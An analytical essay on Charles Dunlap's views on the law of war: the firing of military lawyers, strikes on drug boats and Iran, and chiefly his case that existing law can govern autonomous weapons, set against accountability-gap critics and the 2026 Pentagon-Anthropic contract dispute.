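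The law protects military lawyers less than Dunlap's post implies. Lesley Wexler and Tony Ghiotto, law professors at the University of Illinois, examined the firings in *Let's Kill All the Lawyers* (Justia Verdict, 2025). They agreed that the firings had no precedent. No earlier president had removed the top lawyers on taking office, and George W. Bush fired none of those who opposed him over torture. But they found that the statutes protect the lawyers' advice and contain almost nothing about removal beyond a four-year term. They also disagreed with Dunlap about appointments. He wrote that a president can nominate only an officer a board has recommended, while Wexler and Ghiotto thought the president could pick any officer who meets the basic requirements.

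Dan Maurer, a law professor and former Army lawyer, doubted that judge advocates could do what critics of the firings expected of them. *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law* (Maurer, 2025) argued that the way the military is organized prevents lawyers in tactical units from guarding against its misuse. Dunlap would presumably reply that commanders value their lawyers, since he wrote that he knew no senior officer who did not. That may be true of the officers he knew, but it is less help with a commander who has just watched the top lawyers lose their jobs. Hegseth also said he would cut the top lawyers' posts from three stars to two, which Dunlap told Air & Space Forces Magazine "sends a disastrous message" about the importance of obeying the law.

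### Drug boats and the war with Iran

Dunlap has been more sympathetic to the administration on the use of force. In the fall of 2025 American forces were sinking boats that the government said were carrying drugs. The Washington Times (2025) counted at least 16 boats and 64 dead by early November. Dunlap told the paper that the government was acting under a "law of war regime" rather than the law enforcement rules the Coast Guard had followed for years. On the paper's podcast he responded to the objection that smugglers are not trying to kill anyone by saying that they want to create addicts, "so they are intending harm." Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* quoted the remark as an explanation of the government's argument, which he may not have been endorsing. The argument is weak, because many crimes involve an intent to harm and very few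 are armed attacks.

In *Attacking Drug Boats* (2025), retired military lawyers Geoffrey Corn and Ken Watkin wrote that the government's claims of self-defense and armed conflict were both "inherently defective." Three months later, Dunlap relied on both men to defend a much larger operation.

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The United Nations Charter bans the use of force against another state unless the Security Council approves it or the state using force is defending itself against an armed attack. In Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), Dunlap offered three grounds that he thought could "plausibly justify" the strikes, but left open whether they were wise.

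He argued first that the war was already under way. Iran-backed militias had killed 603 American troops in Iraq, by the Pentagon's count, and had attacked American forces more than 170 times between October 2023 and early 2024. If an armed conflict already exists, the attacker does not need a new justification for each round of fighting. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that arming and training a foreign militia can be an illegal use of force without being an "armed attack" that allows a military response. The United States has never accepted that distinction, and Dunlap rejected it too. To argue that the conflict had not ended, he cited a 1995 ruling by the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal that the law of war applies until "a general conclusion of peace."

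That ruling is about which rules govern the fighting once it has started, and it does not settle whether a state may start again after a lull. Dunlap quoted an American official on not needing a new justification, but the official was talking about armed groups, not states. Iran could also use the argument to call any strike of its own the next round of the same war.

Dunlap's alternative argument was that Iran posed an imminent threat. The traditional test, from an 1837 border incident, required a danger so immediate that it left "no moment for deliberation." Dunlap wrote that most authorities now ask whether a state is about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. Iran had about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and had expelled inspectors after the American strikes of June 2025. Its air defenses were in ruins but might recover. Their weakness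 made Iran easy to attack but was not evidence that Iran was about to attack. Thirteen years earlier, Dunlap had concluded that the evidence did not justify an attack on Iran's nuclear program. He also quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio's estimate that Iran would become too well armed to stop in "about a year or a year and a half." That estimate left time to try something else, though Dunlap believed that years of failed diplomacy had shown it would not work.

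The last ground he gave was the killing of thousands of Iranian protesters that winter. He compared the case with NATO's air war over Kosovo, which the Security Council had not approved. He quoted a legal study which found that most commentators considered the Kosovo operation unlawful, and he said only that Iran "may be one of those very rare instances" where an exception applies.

Most of the specialists who spoke publicly disagreed with him. Dorf on Law's *Trump's War Against Iran Violates International Law* (2026) had already objected that the Security Council had approved nothing and Iran had launched no armed attack. On April 2, Dannenbaum, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Over 100 international law experts warn*, called the strikes a clear violation of the Charter and raised possible war crimes by the United States. Dunlap had judged the bombing much more favorably, comparing Iran's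 figure of 1,444 civilian casualties with more than 15,000 targets and calling the result "an astonishing level of precision." But an average of about one casualty for every ten targets cannot show whether any particular strike was proportionate.

The government later relied on the first of his arguments. Its legal memorandum of April 21, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), described the campaign as "only the latest round of an ongoing international armed conflict with Iran." Dunlap had urged officials in March to explain their legal reasoning in more detail. But Corn had been making the ongoing-conflict argument since 2023, so there is no reason to think officials took it from Lawfire.

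## His case that existing law can govern autonomous weapons

Dunlap argues that the law of war already governs weapons that pick their own targets, and that banning them would be a mistake. He made this case in a 2016 journal article and again in April 2018, in a debate at Yale, on a panel in Washington and in a blog post. Some of his opponents accept most of his premises, so the disagreement is narrower than the phrase "killer robots" suggests.

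### What counts as autonomous

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon essentially as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a Notre Dame law professor who opposes the weapons, said in the main lecture at the Washington panel that the different camps were coming to agree on this definition. The Brookings Institution's *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2018) records the panel. The Pentagon puts semi-autonomous weapons in a separate class because they attack only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

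Some weapons already in service are hard to classify. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected warships since 1980, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile on its own. Dunlap told the panel that it has a "fully autonomous mode," because no sailor could react fast enough to a swarm. Four days later, in the Lawfire post *Autonomous weapons and the law* (2018), he listed it as semi-autonomous, since sailors supervise it and people have decided in advance which kinds of target it may attack. He reserved "fully autonomous" for machine-learning weapons built on neural networks, which he said did not yet exist.

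That definition covers both weapons whose networks engineers freeze after training and weapons that keep learning in the field. Dunlap's argument works much better for the frozen kind, because the weapon in use is the one engineers tested. A weapon that keeps learning may behave in ways that no test covered.

### The 2016 article

Dunlap's *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) responds to *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, produced with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The report called for a ban on autonomous weapons on the ground that "neither criminal law nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability" for the people involved in using them. This is the accountability gap, the claim that no person could justly be held responsible for unlawful harm done by an autonomous weapon.

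Dunlap starts from the view that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. Reviewers also check whether the user can direct a weapon at a military target, and autonomy alone does not make a weapon fail that or any other part of a weapons review. In 2018, Dunlap added that Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires such reviews, does not make a weapon's legality depend on being able to prosecute someone afterwards. He was right about Article 36, but in a later report Human Rights Watch also relied on human rights law, under which states must prosecute serious violations and compensate the victims.

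His next premise is that no one can "guarantee" accountability for any weapon. Experience supports him. In October 2015 an American gunship with a full human crew destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its personnel and prosecuted none, because it concluded that none of them had known the building was a hospital. But Human Rights Watch could drop the word "guarantee" and still argue that autonomous weapons would make accountability rarer than it already is.

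Dunlap also maintains that existing legal tools are sufficient to hold people accountable "when appropriate," since autonomous weapons are subject to the same rules as other weapons. He concludes that governments should develop norms to control these weapons rather than try to ban them. The words "when appropriate" allow for cases in which a machine kills civilians and nobody deserves punishment.

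### The duty of the person who activates the weapon

The most useful part of Dunlap's argument is a standard for individual responsibility. In the Lawfire post, which credits the idea to the 2016 article, he wrote that "whoever activates the autonomous system must have a reasonable understanding of it." That person must also have reasonable grounds to expect the weapon to comply with the law of war in the circumstances. An officer who fully understands a weapon can therefore still be at fault for using it without those grounds.

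Jens David Ohlin, a law professor at Cornell, had pointed out that many cases would depend on whether a commander was reckless, meaning that he knew of a serious risk and took it anyway, and that international courts have struggled to prosecute recklessness. Dunlap replied that courts could instead ask whether the commander acted reasonably. He cited the Yugoslavia tribunal's judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general convicted over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

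The reply only partly answers the objection. In *Galić*, the judges used the reasonable person to test whether an attack broke the rule of proportionality. To convict the attacker of a crime, they also required willfulness, which in their view included recklessness but not mere negligence. American military law reaches further. A court-martial can convict an officer for neglecting a duty or for killing someone through simple negligence, but only if the officer's own service decides to prosecute.

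Governments have since moved toward a similar standard. In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding political declaration on military AI that calls for "appropriate care" in using these systems. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, a paper written to support a Canadian-led working group on the declaration, interprets that as a conscious decision, made for the particular context and informed by the commander's training and knowledge of the system. This closely resembles Dunlap's standard, though that does not show that he influenced it.

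### A warship and an airliner

Suppose a warship is escorting tankers through a strait. Its interceptor missiles have an automatic mode, in which a computer identifies incoming missiles and fires at them without waiting for the crew. The captain expects an attack and switches the mode on. Twenty minutes later, an interceptor destroys an airliner with 180 people aboard. Deliberately attacking the airliner would have been illegal, but whether anyone is to blame for destroying it depends on what the captain knew.

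If the captain knew that a busy flight path crossed the strait and that nobody had tested the automatic mode around civilian aircraft, then the captain had no reasonable grounds to expect it to operate lawfully there. A prosecutor could then argue that switching it on was reckless.

Now suppose testers had run the system against thousands of simulated airliners, the captain had trained on it and the authorities had closed the airspace. The captain used the automatic mode only in the direction of the threat, and the airliner was far off course and its transponder was not working. The captain meets the standard, so no one is guilty. Dunlap accepts that result. At Brookings he said that terrible things sometimes happen in war "for which there aren't responsibilities, because accidents happen in real life." The transcript credits the remark to the moderator, but it comes directly after the moderator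 called on Dunlap and is evidently Dunlap's.

The standard matters most between these extremes. The captain might read a summary describing the system as safe near civilian traffic and never open the annex, which lists a fault in recognizing climbing aircraft. That would be careless, but a captain who did not know of the fault would probably not be reckless. Dunlap's standard would put the captain at fault, international criminal law probably would not, and an American court-martial could convict the captain of dereliction of duty. If the testers had also left the fault out of the annex, the captain would have acted reasonably and the blame would move to the testers, whose duties are not settled by a standard written for the person who activates the weapon.

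Human control has not prevented such disasters or ensured that someone answers for them. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, on its officers' orders, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. Some of the crew had reported that the plane was descending toward the ship, although the ship's system showed it climbing. The Navy prosecuted nobody. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability.

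### The accountability gap and its proponents

Bonnie Docherty, who wrote *Mind the Gap*, argued in an opinion piece, *Killer Robots and the Laws of Man*, that the weapons would undermine the principle that people should answer for their wrongdoing. A court cannot punish a machine. A commander can be liable for the crimes of subordinates, but a machine has no criminal intent, so there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. The programmer may have worked years earlier and intended no harm. Human Rights Watch later added that operators may not understand a "black box" system well enough to be criminally liable for what it does, and that victims would have trouble winning civil suits against its developers.

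The group also objects that weighing expected civilian deaths against military advantage requires human judgment. In *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), it urged states to ban weapons that lack such control, arguing that this control would protect human dignity, help armies obey the law and promote accountability. According to O'Connell's summary of Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who campaigns against the weapons, control requires a commander to have full awareness of the situation in a specific attack, the ability to notice unexpected changes, time to deliberate and the power to call the attack off. The captain in the strait had none of these when the interceptor fired. Dunlap asks for sound judgment when the weapon is switched on, while Sharkey wants it for every attack.

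Dunlap thinks critics overrate the judgment of soldiers. He shows his students a helmet-camera video of an American in Afghanistan who is drawing enemy fire and shooting back at a general area. He argued that a machine that does not fear being hit could be more careful. The video fairly corrects an idealized picture of combat, but it does not show that a machine would do better. Like Dunlap, Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges critics who assume that lawful fighting requires compassion and human understanding.

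Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, accepts that there is a gap but draws a different conclusion from it. In *War Torts* (2016), she argued that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship, destroy a village or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. War crimes require willful action, so in such a case, she wrote, no one "can—or should—be held criminally liable." She thinks serious violations of this kind are inevitable and proposes making states pay for them through a new category of "war torts" modeled on civil lawsuits for injury.

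### What would settle the disagreement

Dunlap's dispute with Human Rights Watch depends first on whether the law of war requires that there be an individual who can be prosecuted. Dunlap and Crootof both say it does not. After their debate at Yale, he reported "much agreement" with her because her main concerns were testing norms and state responsibility, the rule that a state answers for the wrongful acts of its forces. He told the Brookings audience that this rule might need a "tweak," a much smaller change than creating a new category of tort.

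Part of this is a question of values that evidence cannot resolve, but researchers could compare what happens after autonomous weapons kill civilians with what happens after human crews do. If states investigate, discipline and pay compensation at similar rates, the accountability gap is small in practice. If officers blame the software while its makers blame the officers, Docherty's fear is justified. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, suggests a way to study this. Mistakes in war usually come from a series of linked errors by people and machines, so investigators should trace accountability through the whole system, including the testers in the airliner case.

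The parties also differ on whether anyone can foresee what the machine will do. Dunlap's standard assumes that testing can give a commander good grounds for confidence. He said that to achieve this, engineers would have to build the law into the "nodes" of a neural network, though he admitted that he was not much of a technologist. Engineers cannot write a legal rule into a node. They shape a network's behavior through training and can put limits around it, such as a map boundary, but they have to test it to find out what it has learned. Dunlap was more convincing when he insisted that if testers cannot show that a weapon will operate lawfully, "we can't field it."

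Even very good testing would not remove Crootof's problem. If tests showed that the ship's automatic mode wrongly attacks one in every 100,000 airliners it detects, no captain could predict which one, but a navy that used the system for long enough should expect to shoot one down. Dunlap answers that the machine must do at least as well as a person. To check this, a military would need the error rates of crews and machines in the same conditions, including combat against an enemy trying to fool the sensors. He hoped the Pentagon could learn from civilian industry's tests, but these rarely include such an enemy. He also expected the threat of lawsuits to push companies toward better testing, though American courts often shield military contractors from suits over equipment built to government specifications.

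Dunlap called efforts to ban autonomous weapons "profoundly ill-conceived and, frankly, pointless." He thought the weapons were inevitable because they act faster than people can, and he expected China and Russia to build them regardless of any treaty. He recalled that earlier attempts to restrict submarines with special rules had collapsed in wartime. He also argued that a ban fixes the law at one moment in a technology's development. For example, he thought the 1995 ban on blinding lasers might look odd once doctors could give blind people bionic eyes. That possibility is a poor reason to drop a rule that protects soldiers' sight now, and the laser ban has largely held.

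Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) argued that a preemptive ban was achievable and likely to work. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell blamed the lack of one on a way of thinking that puts military superiority first and has united China, Russia and the United States. Other bans have a mixed record. The 1997 landmine treaty greatly reduced the use of mines, although those three countries never joined it. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26. States would face the same pressure to leave a ban on autonomous weapons, which would also be harder to verify because a software update can turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one. The best test of a ban would be whether states that sign it comply when they face an enemy that did not sign.

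Dunlap also warned that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. He told the Brookings audience that it might one day be illegal not to use an autonomous weapon, because commanders must choose the means of attack that best protects civilians. He cited Article 51 of the Additional Protocol, but the duty is in Article 57 and covers only feasible precautions. His argument is sound if the machines prove more accurate, which his opponents doubt.

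### The Anthropic dispute and the UN talks

Dunlap returned to the subject in *Autonomous Systems & International Norms* (2020), a journal article with three co-authors, and in *The Law of Armed—and Unmanned—Conflict* (2021), a piece for West Point's Modern War Institute. His fullest explanation of the activation standard is from 2018.

In early 2026 the issue became a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "all lawful purposes." *Pentagon Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026) explains that the company insisted on prohibiting mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according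 to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The formal notice followed on March 4. SecurityWeek reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, traced the clash to a debate about Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system.

Dunlap's earlier work does not clearly favor either side. The Pentagon's phrase "all lawful purposes" fits his view that existing law is enough, and he thought machine speed was most necessary in missile defense. But he said nobody should field a weapon without good reason to expect it to operate lawfully. He left that decision to the military and did not consider what should happen when the company that built the system disagrees.

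No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the general law of war and each country's weapons reviews govern them. In 2018 O'Connell predicted that UN talks in Geneva would produce a protocol or at least a declaration that November. Dunlap correctly expected no significant agreement soon. In February 2026, after about a decade of effort, governments were still deciding whether new binding rules were needed, according to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026). They were due to debate draft language on limits and obligations again from March 2 to 6. Dunlap had thought the talks might still help governments develop norms for testing the weapons, an approach he preferred to a ban.
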